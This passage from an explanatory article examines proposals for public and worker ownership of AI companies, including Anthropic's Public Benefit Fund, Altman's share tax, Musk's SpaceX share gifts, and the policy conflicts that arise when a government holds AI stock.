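Alaska's state government also had the advantage of already owning much of the oil. The US government doesn't own the AI companies, so it would have to buy shares, take them as a tax or persuade the companies to give them away.

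Anthropic also suggests giving workers part ownership of AI companies, without saying which workers. If only the companies' own employees qualified, the plan would mostly benefit well-paid engineers, many of whom already own shares. It would help an analyst displaced by AI only if it included people who work elsewhere or have lost their jobs.

### Altman, Sanders and Trump

Shortly before the essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public wealth fund that would hold stock in AI companies, including OpenAI. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* that the fund would spread the companies' wealth among the public.

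Altman had supported public ownership for years. In his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", he proposed taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. A fund would distribute the shares to all adults, along with money from a tax on land. If a company issued new shares to pay the tax, its original owners would hold about 78% of the company after ten years. Sanders's one-time 50% tax would transfer ownership much faster.

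Even if the public owned half of the AI and chip companies, the payouts would probably be a welcome addition to a salary but would not make people very rich. Amodei has imagined these companies being worth $30 trillion in total. If a public fund owned half of that and paid out 4% a year, it would distribute $600 billion, or about $2,200 per adult, which is less than a fifth of a $12,000 basic income. President Trump was more optimistic on the day Amodei's essay was published, saying that "the public will become very rich" if AI companies gave something back.

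### Gifts of shares

Since June, AI companies and their founders have made several voluntary offers of shares. The most relevant to job loss is Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund, which would start with 5% of the company's shares. Anthropic cites harm to workers as an example of a problem the fund could address. Each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline, the board may add another 2% of the company's shares. If the baseline were the June valuation of $965 billion, the first rise and the added shares could increase the fund's stake from about $48 billion to $101 billion.

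$48 billion comes to about $180 each if divided among all US adults, or about $8,000 each if divided among 6 million displaced workers. Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good" when the founders' and employees' pledges are included, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, objects that the fund will be an ordinary limited liability company, not a charitable foundation. In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), he points out that it wouldn't have to give anything away and that Anthropic could take the money back. Anthropic says it chose this structure so it could switch between forms of giving, and that the fund won't use the shares for lobbying or political donations. That is a reason for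 flexibility, but it doesn't answer Dean's objection, whereas a binding minimum payout would.

Elon Musk responded to the announcement by urging Anthropic to give shares to the public, then promised SpaceX stock to every American child. According to *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026), Anthropic did not say whether its fund would give shares directly to Americans. In November, SpaceX, which makes rockets and develops AI, said it would give one share to every active Trump Account, and Musk said he would match it. At that week's price, the two shares were worth about $255.

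If all of the nearly 70 million accounts qualified, the gift would be worth almost $18 billion. SpaceX hasn't said whether unclaimed accounts qualify. Musk also says he will donate another share to every child each year, but Lin notes that neither Musk nor SpaceX has explained how.

Reuters' *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026) reported on 20 November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected one of Anthropic's founders to make a large gift to Trump accounts within weeks. He did not name the donor or give the amount. A gift to these children's accounts would spread ownership of AI, but it would not help an adult who has just lost a job.

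### Who pays for the shares

If the government buys AI shares for the public, taxpayers' money goes to existing shareholders, who also keep all the growth in the shares' value before the purchase. Anthropic, for example, reached its June valuation months before ordinary investors could buy its shares on the stock market. This is a strong argument for starting early, or for having companies give up shares instead of selling them.

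When a company creates new shares for the public, its existing owners bear the cost, because each then owns a smaller part of it. Lin calculates that SpaceX's half of the gift would reduce existing shareholders' stakes by about 0.5%. Musk owns roughly 45% of the company, so he would bear nearly half of the cost.

Taxpayers can end up paying for donations too. Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, told Marketplace that if Musk donated $10 billion in shares through a charitable vehicle, he could save about $7 billion in taxes. Her estimate concerned Musk's original pledge in October, before SpaceX offered to provide half of the shares. Madoff also doubted that a single share, then worth about $150, would help the child who received it.

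### Whether exposed workers should own AI shares

Shares in AI companies could act as a kind of insurance for workers exposed to AI, because the companies might do best when these workers lose their jobs. This gives the workers an unusual reason to put their savings into one industry, which financial advisers usually warn against.

But the insurance could fail if cheap or free models force AI companies to charge little more than their costs. AI could then replace the analyst while AI companies' shares fall, and the gains might go to the banks and insurers that use AI to cut staff. A broad index fund owns those firms as well as AI companies, so it covers more of the ways income could move from workers to owners. For most people, it is probably better insurance than shares in a single AI company.

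Holding shares in a single company can be risky. SpaceX's share price, for example, fell 15%, from about $150 on 20 October to $127.44 on 25 November. Under the September rules, families generally can't sell donated shares for five years or until the child gains access to the account, whichever comes first, so they can't spread the risk by moving the money into an index fund. This risk is a much stronger objection to putting a worker's main savings into AI shares than to giving free shares to children, who are still better off than if they received nothing.

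### A government that profits from AI

Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous AI models, which could conflict with public ownership of the companies that make them. If a public fund owned half of a company worth $1 trillion, and blocking the company's new model cut its value by 10%, the fund would lose $50 billion. Officials might hesitate to block it, particularly if people without jobs relied on the fund's dividends.

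The government already has a similar interest because it taxes company profits. A public fund could reduce the conflict by owning shares across the whole economy, and Congress could put independent managers in charge of it. With individual accounts, the government would not own the shares, but tens of millions of families would have a reason to oppose rules that lower AI companies' share prices.

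Congress could also limit the fund to nonvoting shares, which would stop officials from using it to control the companies. But that would leave control with the founders and other large shareholders. A dividend alone would not restore the political leverage that Amodei fears people will lose along with their work. Even voting shares may not help much if they are few. Lin reports that each share SpaceX is giving away carries one vote, yet Musk would still control about 82% of the company's votes.
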